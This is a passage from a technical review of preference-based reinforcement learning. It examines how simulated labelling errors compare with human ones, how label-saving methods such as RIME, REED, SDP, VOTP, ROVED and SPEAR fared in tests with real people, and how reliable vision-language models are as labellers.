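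On Walker with 30% errors, the loss threshold settled at about 0.97. If the reward model gives clips A and B totals of 3 and 2, the software keeps a label for A, which has a loss of 0.31, and discards a label for B, which has a loss of 1.31. If the predicted gap were 7 points, it would change a label for B to A. When the predicted totals are within half a point, it keeps either label.

The filter checks labels against a reward model trained on those same labels, so if the model learns something wrong early on, the filter can exclude the labels that would correct it. To give the reward model a better start, Cheng and colleagues first train it to predict the novelty bonus that drives PEBBLE's exploration. Without this step, the Walker score with a 30% error rate fell from 741 to 457, barely above PEBBLE's 431.

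Averaged over five error rates of up to 30%, RIME beat PEBBLE on five of six tasks and tied on the running robot Cheetah. RIME's return on Quadruped was 416 against PEBBLE's 209, and its success rate on Button Press was 86% against 50%. Three other methods designed to learn from fewer labels all did worse than PEBBLE on every task, which suggests that learning more from each label also makes a method more sensitive to wrong labels.

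The simulations used far more labels than a small team could collect. Hammer required 80,000 labels at the highest error rate. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, labeling would take 67 to 111 hours for a single training run.

### Five students and a 40% error rate

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students from unrelated fields, who knew only that the one-legged Hopper should do backflips. Each student labelled clips for RIME and PEBBLE in a shuffled order, without knowing which method each clip came from. The budget was 100 labels in batches of 10. Labelling took about five minutes, or 20 including the waits between batches.

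RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE, although the students disagreed with OpenAI's hand-written backflip reward on nearly 40% of queries. Cheng and colleagues call this an error rate. If the students' preferences had matched the reward exactly and they had flipped 40% of their answers at random, their 100 labels would have carried about as much information as four error-free ones.

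Four perfect answers would hardly be enough to teach a backflip, and a filter cannot add information that the labels lack. In the study's simulations, RIME failed on Cheetah even with 10,000 labels when 40% of them were randomly flipped. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the students' disagreement was not random error. They may have judged clear pairs well but close ones inconsistently, or preferred a different style of backflip from the one the formula favours.

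### Mistakes on clips that look alike

People probably make more mistakes when two clips are similar, and common ways of choosing queries make such pairs more frequent. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that choosing queries by disagreement favours pairs with nearly equal reward totals.

Suppose one reward model overestimates the gap between two clips' total rewards by one point, and another underestimates it by one point. If the totals are really equal, the models give the first clip a 73% and a 27% chance of being preferred. If the first clip's total is really four points higher, they give it 99% and 95%. The software sends the equal pair to the labeller because the two predictions for that pair are further apart.

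A scripted teacher without faults answers such pairs perfectly, so a simulation shows the benefit of the selection rule but not the wrong answers it would draw from people. This may be one reason active selection has done better with scripted labels than with labels from a crowd. However, the proof covers only reward totals, and a person may find two clips with equal totals easy to tell apart by how they look. Mu and colleagues propose that the agent first learn a set of distinct skills, before any labelling, and then favour queries that compare skills with clearly different predicted returns.

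In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested the effect of errors that depend on the query. They trained RIME on the same six tasks at error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs each. The label budgets were 1,000 for Walker and Cheetah, 4,000 for Quadruped, 20,000 for two arm tasks and 80,000 for Hammer.

At each error rate, they compared random flips with the same share of flips concentrated on particular pairs of clips. Some teachers erred on pairs with similar recorded states and actions, and others on pairs that the learner's reward model gave similar total rewards. Others combined these two criteria, and some erred on pairs whose joint torques differed greatly.

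Whether errors fell on random or similar pairs had a large effect on RIME's average return, but the direction depended on the task. With a 10% error rate on Hammer, moving the errors from random pairs to similar ones cut the return from 4,058 to 1,378. With a 40% error rate on Walker, the same change raised it from 120 to 360.

Two opposing effects could explain this. Errors on similar clips are harder to filter, because the reward model predicts similar total rewards for them and RIME's threshold accepts either answer. But a mistake between two nearly equal clips usually does little harm, as Li and colleagues point out. In hammering, though, a small difference in position can decide whether the tool hits its target, so similar clips may still differ a lot in reward.

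They then ran three learners without a filter on the walking and running tasks: PEBBLE; SURF, which adds labels predicted by its own reward model; and RUNE, which rewards the agent for exploring where its reward models disagree. The table compares RIME with PEBBLE at a 30% error rate.

| Where the errors fall | Walker, RIME | Walker, PEBBLE | Cheetah, RIME | Cheetah, PEBBLE | Quadruped, RIME | Quadruped, PEBBLE |
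|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random pairs | 363 | 535 | 473 | 466 | 313 | 130 |
| Similar clips | 517 | 361 | 381 | 399 | 214 | 136 |
| Close predicted totals | 498 | 280 | 182 | 322 | 195 | 146 |
| Similar clips and close totals | 369 | 391 | 295 | 514 | 156 | 154 |

Cheetah is the clearest case against filtering. When the teacher's errors fell on pairs that were both similar and close in predicted total, PEBBLE beat RIME at every error rate. At a 40% error rate, PEBBLE averaged 280 and RIME averaged almost zero.

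Li and colleagues report that RIME was not the best of the four learners in 94% of settings on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, but their tables give 81%, 50% and 28%. Being the best of four is also a demanding standard when each score is an average of five erratic runs. Against PEBBLE alone, RIME lost 30 of the 84 comparisons with query-dependent errors (36%) and 4 of the 12 with random errors (33%). Outside Cheetah, then, the experiments give little sign that query-dependent errors cancel RIME's advantage.

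The simulated mistakes are also more damaging than human ones. To simulate a 20% error rate, Li and colleagues reverse every answer on the 20% of pairs with the closest predicted totals. A person who couldn't tell the clips in those pairs apart would guess and be right about half the time, so the overall error rate would be only about 10%. Consistently wrong answers are also worse than guesses because they train the reward model to learn the opposite ranking.

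### Fitting the faults to human answers

All these teachers have settings that researchers could estimate from recorded human answers, but Lee, Cheng, Li and their colleagues don't report doing so. Lee and colleagues set $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ for every task, although the same $\beta$ produces more mistakes on tasks with smaller rewards. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors that are more like human ones, and Li and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

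Knox and colleagues fitted choice rules to people's answers in the delivery game. Allowing for random answers didn't improve the fit, which is some evidence against a constant flip rate, at least among attentive people.

A basic fit would be simple. With a reward gap of $g$ between two clips, a teacher that combines random choice with flips picks the better one with probability

$$\epsilon + (1 - 2\epsilon)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta g}}.$$

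Suppose people pick the clip with the higher task reward 95% of the time when the reward gap is very large, and 60% of the time when the gap is one point. The large gaps give $\epsilon = 0.05$, and the one-point gap then gives $\beta = 0.45$. The share of "equal" answers at each gap would set the tie threshold. Apple's 280,000 judgements would be well suited to estimating these parameters, since the task rewards are known and 50 people answered each query.

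The fit would still count every departure from the task reward as a mistake. Fitting to the drone annotator's answers would therefore produce a scripted teacher that makes many mistakes, even if the annotator had consistently preferred a different kind of loop. Repeating queries would again help distinguish mistakes from a difference in taste.

### What the simulations leave out

*B-Pref*'s teachers answer instantly and never tire. Kaufmann and colleagues expect people's answers to deteriorate over a long session, and mention survey respondents who give the same answer regardless of the question. The researchers knew of no study that had measured such fatigue in reinforcement learning. People also gain experience with a task, so their error rate could fall before it rises.

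The timing of errors matters as well as their average rate. Suppose a labeller flips 5% of answers in the first half of training and 25% in the second. By the formula above, the labels carry about as much information in total as they would with a constant 15% error rate. But each late label carries less than a third as much information as an early one, and the late labels are the ones that cover the trained policy's behaviour.

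Kaufmann and colleagues note that people may take anything from seconds to minutes to answer, so learning algorithms should be able to cope with late labels. *B-Pref* doesn't simulate this delay either, so it can't test whether they do.

A labeller's misunderstanding causes consistent errors, unlike random flips. If a labeller believes that a robot should crouch when the researchers want it to stand, every answer about posture will be wrong, and more labels from that person will only reinforce the error in the reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues describe researchers who reduced such problems by giving labellers detailed guidelines or letting them ask questions in a chat.

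People's standards can also change. A labeller may find a stumbling walk impressive in the first batch and poor an hour later, after seeing better ones. The rising skip threshold in *B-Pref* imitates this only crudely, because the teacher stops answering but never reverses an earlier judgement. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a clip can look better or worse depending on what the labeller has just seen, whereas *B-Pref*'s teachers judge each pair independently of the previous one.

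The largest omission is a teacher whose goal differs from the task reward. Every teacher in these studies starts from the task reward and then distorts or withholds some of the answers. None could have rewarded the Enduro driver for closing in on another car before the score changed, or marked down a walker that earned the maximum score on one leg. Researchers could simulate a teacher with a different goal by generating labels from a second reward function, such as one that rewards calm movement, and scoring the policy by both functions.

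## Label-saving methods tested with real people

Researchers usually measure how many labels a method saves by testing it with a scripted teacher that makes no mistakes. This may make methods that draw strong conclusions from each answer look better than they are. When Cheng and colleagues flipped some of the scripted labels, three methods designed to need fewer labels did worse than PEBBLE. Savings measured with scripted labels may therefore shrink or disappear when people provide the labels.

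Four methods show how far label-saving has been tested with real people. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) introduced REED, which makes the reward model learn how actions change the agent's situation. SDP, from *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, first trains the reward model on examples of poor behaviour. *Residual Reward Models* adds a learned correction to a rough reward that the researchers supply. VOTP, from *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, copies a few labels to similar unlabelled clips.

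The table lists the experiments in which both the new method and an ordinary baseline learned from human labels.

| Method | People | Tasks | Human labels per run | Runs per method and task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| REED | none | – | – | – |
| SDP | 16 | 2 | 40 or 48 | 7 or 12 |
| Residual reward models | 5 | 1 | 400 | 5 |
| VOTP, simulated Hopper | a research team | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| VOTP, real robot arm | 1 | 2 | 5 or 10 | not stated |

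### REED: learning from unlabelled steps

A reward model normally learns only from labelled clips. Fifty queries, each comparing two 50-step clips, cover at most 5,000 steps, while the simulated walker takes 500,000 steps during training. REED also uses the unlabelled steps. It trains a network to turn each state and action into a list of numbers from which a single linear layer can predict the next state. Because a linear layer can compute so little, the list must already contain information about what the action will do. The reward model computes its rewards from the same list, so a label about one action also changes the rewards of other actions with similar results.

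Metcalf and colleagues tried two ways of training the prediction. The first uses the loss

$$L = -\cos(\hat y, y),$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted next state and $y$ the actual one, both in compressed form. The loss is lowest when the two point in the same direction. In the contrastive version, the network has to pick the true next state from a batch of candidates. The cosine loss has a loophole, because a network that compresses every state to the same numbers makes perfect predictions. This often happened on the robot-arm tasks, where different observations look much alike.

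The next table gives normalized returns, where 1 means a policy did as well as one trained on the task reward. Each score is the average of ten runs with error-free scripted labels.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, cosine | REED, contrastive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
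| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

With 50 labels, REED matches PEBBLE with 500 only on Quadruped, and only in its cosine version, although the study's abstract says that REED with 50 labels matches existing methods with 500 on all three tasks. On Quadruped with 50 labels, the better version of REED reaches 65% of the task-reward policy's performance. The abstract gives 83%, which is the figure for MRN, a competing method, in the results table.

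The evidence better supports a fourfold saving in labels. On Walker, the contrastive version of REED scored 0.85 with 250 labels, the same as PEBBLE with 1,000. On Quadruped, it scored 1.1 with 500 labels, compared with PEBBLE's 0.94 with 2,000. Most of this saving remained when the script answered 10% of queries wrongly. With those errors, REED scored 0.73 on Walker with 250 labels, compared with PEBBLE's 0.76 with 1,000.

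On the arm tasks, REED's gains may come from its network rather than from predicting the next state. The network processes states and actions separately before combining them. With 2,500 labels on Button Press, PEBBLE scored 0.37, PEBBLE with the new network but no prediction task scored 0.58, and the full method scored 0.49. On Sweep Into, the three scores were 0.15, 0.33 and 0.21. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the network makes no meaningful difference, which fits the results on the walking tasks but not on these two.

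Simulated teachers, not people, provided all the feedback in these experiments. The survey of 45 studies in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data* lists the REED paper twice, once with 40 human users and once with none. If the first entry is a mistake, 21 of 44 studies tested their method with people, rather than 22 of 45.

REED would be worth testing with people because the argument for it is partly about them. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people judge the outcomes of actions, so a reward model should account for those outcomes. A scripted teacher only adds up the rewards for states and actions, so tests with one can't show whether REED helps more with human labels. Three of the four researchers later worked on the Apple crowd study, where the crowd and the script labeled the same clips in the first round. For this test, the team could fit reward models with and without REED to both sets of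 labels.

### SDP: starting from known failures

An untrained reward model gives arbitrary scores even to obvious failures, so people have to use some of their answers to correct those scores. SDP corrects many of these scores in advance. An agent acts at random for 50,000 steps, the software labels every step with the lowest possible reward, and the reward model learns to predict that value. The agent then practises briefly before the first query, so people don't have to compare more random behaviour.

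Some of these marks are wrong because a random policy occasionally earns a little reward, but the error is small as long as the behaviour is poor. The method failed on data from a fully trained agent because it trained the reward model to treat good behaviour as worthless.

The researchers tested SDP with scripted labels by adding it to four algorithms on nine tasks, with five runs each. SDP significantly improved either the final score or the speed of learning in 23 of 36 comparisons and never made results significantly worse. On Walker with 100 labels, for example, PEBBLE's final return rose from 174 to 490. The ordinary algorithms received the same random data without the reward marks, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gains.

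The human experiment compared SDP with PEBBLE on two tasks. Seven people labelled clips of a pendulum that the agent had to swing up and balance, and twelve labelled clips of a similar task with a pole on a moving cart. Three people did both. Each person labelled one run of each method. In both tasks, SDP did significantly better on at least one of the two measures.

On the cart task, policies trained with SDP averaged a final return of 614 with labels from participants with a computing background and 649 with labels from the others. In the main experiments, SDP with PEBBLE averaged 534 with 48 scripted labels. The network sizes and training lengths differed, so people's labels weren't necessarily better, but there is no sign that SDP needs a scripted teacher.

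Everyone labelled for both methods, although the paper calls the design "between-subjects", which normally means that different people test each method. The researchers could therefore have compared the two policies that each person trained, which would have removed differences between people from the comparison, but the statistical test they describe treats the two groups of runs as unrelated. They also don't report which method people labelled for first, so practice or fatigue may have favoured one method.

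The experiment is weaker evidence that anyone can use the method. Twelve of the 16 participants had expertise in AI or machine learning, and only three came from outside computer science. On the pendulum, policies averaged 642 for people with a computing background and 328 for the others. This difference was not statistically significant, but a test with seven people could easily have missed a real effect.

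The results also don't show how many labels SDP saves. SDP did better than PEBBLE with 40 or 48 labels, but each task had only one label budget, so we can't tell how many labels PEBBLE would have needed to match SDP.

Asking for fewer labels may not save participants much time. A session of 80 or 96 answers took 1 to 1.5 hours. Even at 15 seconds per answer, which is slow for two-second clips, answering would have taken only 20 to 24 minutes. The rest presumably went on instructions, practice and waiting for the agents to train. At that rate, halving the number of labels would shorten the session by 10 to 12 minutes.

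### Residual reward models: correcting a rough guess

Researchers who can't write a complete reward function can often write part of one. A residual reward model keeps this partial reward, called the prior, and learns only a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r_0(s,a)).$$

Here $r_0$ is the prior and $r'$ is the correction, a neural network whose output lies between −1 and 1. Training on the labels changes only $r'$.

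Suppose a robot arm has to open a window, and the prior penalises the distance between its hand and the handle. In clip A, the arm hovers near the handle, for a total of −1. In clip B, it starts further away but opens the window, for a total of −3. The prior alone gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. If a person chooses B, the correction has to raise B's total by more than two points relative to A's to make B the more likely choice. An extra 0.05 per step for B adds 2.5 points over 50 steps and raises B's chance from 12% to 62%.

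The researchers tried priors written by hand, written by the language model GPT-5, and learned from demonstrations. Their main experiments with scripted labels covered eight tasks, with ten runs each and 500 to 10,000 labels. All three priors improved on PEBBLE overall. When the researchers cut the labels on Meta-World from 50 to 5 per batch, or 500 in total, PEBBLE's success rate dropped below 60%, while the hand-written and language-model priors kept success at 85% or higher.

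The gains shrank quickly as the scripted teacher made more mistakes. On Button Press, a hand-written prior raised MRN's success rate from 16% to 98.8% when 10% of labels were wrong. When 15% were wrong, it raised the rate from 2.3% to 46%. Ibarz and colleagues observed human error rates of 5% to 10%, and other studies have found higher ones. A small increase in human error could therefore remove much of the benefit.

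*Residual Reward Models* also argues against training a reward model on one kind of data and then continuing with preferences. In its test, a reward model learned from demonstrations barely changed after the training loss was switched, and its policy's success rate stalled at 20%. SDP makes a similar switch, from predicting fixed rewards to predicting preferences, and works with both scripted and human labels. So the failure isn't inevitable, and may depend on what the model learned first.

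In the human test, five volunteers labelled clips of the window task. Residual reward models and PEBBLE were each run five times, with 400 human labels per run. Residual reward models learned faster and succeeded more often. Their prior was the distance between hand and handle, as in the example. The task reward combines closeness to the handle with how far the window has moved, so the prior supplied one of its two components. Some of the saving in labels therefore came from work done by whoever wrote the prior instead of by the volunteers.

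The volunteers' labels are also not independent of the scripted teacher, because the interface displayed each clip's total task reward. The researchers asked volunteers to avoid ties and suggested using the reward as a guide when they couldn't decide. This would bring human labels closest to scripted ones on the pairs where people would otherwise guess.

The effect could be large. Suppose a volunteer judges 70% of pairs by eye with 95% accuracy and can't tell the clips apart in the other 30%. If the volunteer guesses on those, 81.5% of all answers will match the task reward, compared with 96.5% if the volunteer follows the displayed number. By the formula used earlier for flipped labels, 400 answers would be equivalent to about 159 error-free labels with guessing and 346 with the displayed number.

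The researchers reply that displaying the totals doesn't turn people into scripted teachers. In one example they give, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy. This shows that volunteers sometimes ignored the totals, but the overall agreement rate would be better evidence of how often they followed them.

Both methods learned from labels collected with the same interface, so the display doesn't necessarily favour residual reward models over PEBBLE. In the simulations, the prior helped most when labels contained errors, so more accurate labels could even have reduced its advantage. But the test can't show how either method would perform with people who judged from the clips alone.

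The team also tested policies on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cube and move it to a target. After 600,000 steps of simulated training, policies trained with residual reward models succeeded in 85% of attempts, while those trained with PEBBLE never succeeded. All the labels used to train these policies came from the task reward, so the experiment tests how well the policies work outside the simulator but adds no evidence about human labels.

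### VOTP: copying labels to similar clips

VOTP works with a fixed dataset and as few as five labelled pairs. A network trained on videos of human activities turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar-looking clips have similar lists. VOTP then uses optimal transport to match labelled clips to unlabelled ones so that the matched lists are as close as possible overall. One clip can be matched in part to several others.

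Suppose a person preferred clip A to clip B, and the software has to label a new pair, C and D. Write $m_{AC}$ for the share of the matching that links A to C. With one labelled pair, the score in favour of C is

$$\frac{m_{AC}\,m_{BD} - m_{AD}\,m_{BC}}{0.25}.$$

If A matches C with a share of 0.4 and D with 0.1, and B matches C with 0.1 and D with 0.4, the score is $(0.16 - 0.01)/0.25 = 0.6$. A perfect match of A with C and B with D would score 1. When there is more than one labelled pair, the software combines their scores and keeps a copied label only if the result is far enough from zero. The threshold was between 0.15 and 0.45, depending on the dataset.

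The researchers compared VOTP with an ordinary reward model that learned from the same ten labels. Both used IQL to train the policy, with five runs per dataset.

| Training signal | Hopper medium-replay, human labels | Three other locomotion datasets, scripted labels | Four arm tasks, scripted labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reward model | 36.5 | 75.0 | 31.0 |
| VOTP | 91.1 | 93.4 | 67.6 |
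| Task reward | 87.5 | 95.7 | 71.0 |

The dataset in the first column also used human labels, the expert ones from *Preference Transformer*, but this is easy to miss because it is explained in a footnote. On this dataset, VOTP beat the ordinary model by 55 points with ten human labels. Flow-to-Better, which also uses unlabelled data, scored almost as high, at 90.5, but took about two days per run, compared with less than two hours for VOTP.

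The researchers say they used human labels on this dataset because scripted labels didn't work for the baselines, even in large numbers. Yet they also report a score of 91.3 there for an ordinary reward model given scripted labels for all the additional pairs. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and the choice of labels for this dataset may have affected the comparison.

On the other seven datasets, VOTP's average fell only from 78.6 with scripted labels to 75.5 with human labels. The text describing this test mentions six datasets, but 78.6 is the average of all seven. Two of the arm tasks have identical scripted scores, which could be a coincidence rather than a copying error, since their spreads differ (5.4 and 7.4) and each score represents 72 successes in 125 attempts.

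Most of the loss came from Walker2d medium-expert, where VOTP's score fell by 17 points. With ten scripted labels, VOTP had led the ordinary reward model there by less than five points, so the drop could have eliminated that lead. But human labels might have lowered the ordinary model's score just as much. Determining whether VOTP kept its lead requires comparing both methods' scores on the same human labels.

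VOTP may be particularly sensitive to labelling mistakes because, in the simulations, it starts with ten labels and draws on 10,000 unlabelled pairs for locomotion or 50,000 for the arm. If a labeller errs on 10% of queries, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten labels is wrong, rising to 89% at a 20% error rate. VOTP may then copy the mistake to many similar clips, and the new labels will be consistent with one another, so they won't look like errors.

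One person supplied five labels for teaching a real robot arm to lift a banana and ten for teaching it to open a drawer. VOTP succeeded in eight of ten attempts at lifting the banana and seven of ten at opening the drawer, while the ordinary reward model succeeded in five of ten on each task. Both methods learned from the same person's labels, without a scripted teacher. But 15 successes in 20 attempts against 10 in 20 is weak evidence that VOTP is better. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 19% of the time.

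### Designing a convincing human test

To find out whether an advantage survives real labels, researchers need to train both the new method and the baseline on both kinds of label. The change in the advantage is then

$$(\text{new}_{\text{human}} - \text{baseline}_{\text{human}}) - (\text{new}_{\text{script}} - \text{baseline}_{\text{script}}).$$

Suppose a method raises the score from 60 to 80 with scripted labels and from 50 to 55 with human labels. It still helps with human labels, but by 5 points instead of 20. A test that trained only the new method on human labels would show the drop from 80 to 55, but not whether the method still helped.

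To measure how many labels a method saves, researchers also need to compare it with a baseline at several label counts. With a fixed dataset, they could collect 200 labels from each person and train both methods on random subsets of 25, 50, 100 and 200. If the baseline needs 100 labels to match what the new method achieves with 25, the saving is fourfold. The smaller subsets require no extra labelling. Online methods need more labelling to test, because each run produces its own clips for people to judge.

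The number of people matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose researchers train both methods on each person's labels and count how many people get a better policy from the new one. If the methods were equally good, the same method would win for all five of five people 6% of the time by chance. With twelve people, one method would win for at least ten only 4% of the time. Ten runs on one person's labels can't replace ten people, because the runs all share that person's mistakes and tastes.

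Repeated runs are still necessary, since training on the same labels can succeed in one run and fail in the next. With twelve people, two methods, four label budgets and three runs of each combination, the experiment needs 288 training runs. Labeling would take much less time than training. At five seconds per answer, each person would label for about 17 minutes, or 3.3 hours for the whole group, while training would take up to 576 hours of computing at VOTP's speed of under two hours per run.

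The labellers should see only the clips and a description of the goal in words, and be free to call a tie or say they can't tell. In an online test, the software can mix the queries from both methods without revealing which method each came from, as Cheng and colleagues did with their five students. This also spreads practice and fatigue evenly across the methods. To measure how much a displayed reward changes people's answers, researchers could show it to a randomly chosen half of the labellers and compare how often each half agrees with the script.

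## Preference labels generated by language and vision models

Researchers can also reduce the number of human labels they need by having a model answer most of the preference queries. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images paired with text, needs only an instruction such as "open the door" to compare two clips of a robot arm. A scripted teacher needs a task reward to make the same comparison, so a model can also label clips for tasks where nobody has written a reward.

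However, these models make systematic errors. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that language models used as judges favour longer answers, answers in the first position, and answers from models similar to themselves. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors but not of these biases.

### How ROVED divides the queries

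Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, combine many cheap model labels with a limited number of better ones. Their method, ROVED, uses a small embedding model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers. The reward for an image measures how closely its list matches that of the task description:

$$r_t = \frac{\langle F_L(l),\, F_I(o_t)\rangle}{\|F_L(l)\|\;\|F_I(o_t)\|}.$$

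Here $l$ is the description, $o_t$ is the image at step $t$, and $F_L$ and $F_I$ are the parts of the model that process text and images. The software sums these rewards over each 50-step segment and labels the segment with the higher total as better.

ROVED then checks each label against the reward model, using RIME's filter to decide whether to keep or reverse it. RIME ignores labels too uncertain to keep or reverse, but ROVED sends some of those queries to an "oracle", a more reliable labeller that can answer only a fixed number of queries.

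If the reward model rates two clips equally, the method keeps the embedding model's label. The oracle therefore labels pairs on which the two models disagree, rather than pairs with close reward model ratings.

Each run uses 30,000 labels in total. The oracle provides 250 at the start. Every 3,000 steps, the software draws 128 new pairs and sends up to 32 of the uncertain ones to the oracle, until the budget runs out. The oracle's labels also train two small layers added to the embedding model. The layers also learn from unlabelled images, by predicting which action the robot took between one image and the next.

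*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) tests ROVED on eight Meta-World tasks, with five runs each. It reports that ROVED matched PEBBLE's success rates with 50% to 80% fewer oracle labels. The paper's project page gives the label counts for four tasks.

| Task | Oracle labels, ROVED | Oracle labels, PEBBLE | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Door close | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
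| Window close | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Button press | 1,500 | 4,000 | 62.5% |
| Drawer open | 5,000 | 25,000 | 80% |

Reusing layers trained on opening a door reduced the oracle labels needed for opening a drawer by 90%, to 2,500, not counting the labels used for the door. *Preference VLM* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reports a similar reduction for a second task, from 2,000 labels to 500. If the first task needed 1,000 labels instead of 2,000, the total for both tasks would fall by 62.5%, compared with 75% for the second task alone.

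### Was the oracle a person?

Ghosh and colleagues write that the oracle may be a human or a large vision-language model, but they describe no human labellers. *Preference VLM* calls the labels "human feedback", but its account of the experiments doesn't mention any labellers either. Five runs of PEBBLE with 25,000 labels each would require 125,000 labels, or 174 hours of work at five seconds per label. A script using Meta-World's task reward almost certainly provided these labels.

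The reported reduction in labels was therefore probably measured with error-free labels. People might make more mistakes on the uncertain pairs, and ROVED trains on the oracle's answers without filtering them.

However, some independent labels are necessary. When the filter in *Preference VLM* was run without any oracle labels, policies barely improved. The reward model had learned the embedding model's mistakes, so using it to check new labels made the errors worse. RIME's filter can detect random flips because they don't form a pattern, but mistakes that the embedding model repeats do form one.

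On a few tasks, the team used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large vision-language model, as the oracle. With 10,000 Gemini labels, ROVED did at least as well as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000. RL-VLM-F is an earlier method that takes all its labels from such a model. Gemini took about five seconds per query, roughly as long as the human contractors took in 2017, while the embedding model took less than 0.009 seconds. Sent one at a time, 20,000 queries would take 28 hours with Gemini and three minutes with the embedding model. RL-VLM-F also calls the model twice per query, once to analyse the images and once to choose between them (*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, 2026).

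### When two images look alike

In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often vision-language models fail to answer or choose the wrong image. They tested five models on pairs of frames from recorded demonstrations of robot-arm tasks. The more frames lay between the two images, the easier it was to see which showed more progress.

The table gives averages across the models. The last column uses the flip-rate formula to estimate how many error-free labels the answers to 100 queries are worth.

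| Frames apart | No answer | Correct when answering | Error-free labels per 100 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% | 1 |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% | 14 |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% | 29 |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% | 50 |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% | 71 |

The rows don't all cover the same tasks, and the last covers only drawer opening and button pressing. On those two tasks, the share of unanswered queries fell from 69% at the smallest gap to 28% at the largest. The test used only single images from demonstrations, so it doesn't show how well the models compare failed attempts or different styles of movement.

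With RL-VLM-F's prompt, the models often favoured the second image or attributed details of one image to the other. Wu and colleagues reduced these errors with a prompt that had the model analyse each image separately before comparing them and encouraged it to abstain when unsure.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on reward models for language, shuffles the order of the two answers instead. Shuffling turns a constant preference for one position into random errors, which extra labels can average out. Researchers could also query the labeling model with each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs where it picks the same answer both times, but this takes twice as many queries.

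SPEAR saves queries by estimating the probability that the model will answer. It multiplies this probability by the information gain described earlier for active query selection. A pair with a gain of 0.35 bits and a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.07, while a pair with a gain of 0.20 bits and a 90% chance scores 0.18, so SPEAR sends the second pair.

On drawer opening, SPEAR reached a 30% success rate after 960 queries, and RL-VLM-F after 1,640. The models answered a similar number of these queries, 676 and 729, so SPEAR used fewer mainly by avoiding unanswered queries. Training took 9.1 hours with SPEAR and 13.6 hours with RL-VLM-F, nearly all of it spent on queries, which took about 30 seconds each. A person answering one query every five seconds could label 960 pairs in 80 minutes.

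Across six tasks, SPEAR's policies succeeded in 88.9% of attempts, compared with 65.1% for RL-VLM-F and 51.4% for PEBBLE with a scripted teacher. But SPEAR also begins with a reward function written by a model and explores more widely, and in a separate test these two additions raised the success rate from 25% to 88%. Its lead therefore doesn't show that model labels are better than scripted ones. RL-VLM-F is closer to PEBBLE, but it did much better on window opening (69% against 5%) and worse on button pressing (18% against 41%). The two methods also choose their queries differently.

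For some tests, Wu and colleagues built a scripted teacher that abstains and makes mistakes at the rates they had measured in the models. With this teacher, selecting queries at random led to 14% success on drawer opening, selecting them by information gain alone led to 21%, selecting them by how likely the teacher was to answer led to 70%, and combining the last two criteria led to 81%.

SPEAR also taught a real robot arm three tasks with 500 to 720 model-labelled comparisons each. A person taking five seconds per comparison would have needed at most an hour to label each task. But during more than five hours of training, someone had to reset the object by hand after every 50-step episode (364 times for the drawer). The model labels therefore saved only a small part of the time a person had to spend with the robot.

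### PrefCLM and user corrections

*PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write scripted teachers. Ten copies of GPT-4o each received a description of the task and the simulator and wrote a program that scores a whole segment. These programs labelled every query without further calls to the language model. In one version, an expert first labelled 15 pairs, and the software kept only the programs that agreed well enough with the expert.

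PrefCLM combines the scores using Dempster-Shafer theory, which allows for indecision. Suppose one program divides its score between two clips 80 to 20, and two others divide theirs 45 to 55. A majority vote would choose the second clip, but with PrefCLM's settings, the combined belief is 68% for the first clip, 30% for the second and 2% undecided. This calculation treats the programs as independent, although programs from the same language model probably share some errors. Increasing the number of copies from 10 to 20 barely changed the results.

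Wang and colleagues tested PrefCLM on six simulated tasks with 600 to 5,000 labels each. On most tasks, its policies did about as well as those trained with the benchmark's scripted teacher, and on Button Press and Door Unlock they did better. On Cheetah, the simulated animal ran on both legs when trained with PrefCLM but hopped on its back leg when trained with the scripted teacher. The score on this task was the benchmark's own reward, which did not measure how natural the gait was.

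The team also tested PrefCLM with ten people and a robot arm that feeds a seated person with a spoon. Participants first said what they wanted, then watched the robot three times during training and commented on it. A participant might say that the spoon's path was too direct. The language models revised their programs after each comment, and the software relabelled the stored segments.

Participants rated the resulting policies significantly higher than the original policy and the policies from a version that used a single language model. With this approach, one comment can change thousands of labels. But no group gave ordinary preference labels, so the study doesn't show whether comments or labels make better use of people's time.

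### Mixing human and model labels in language models

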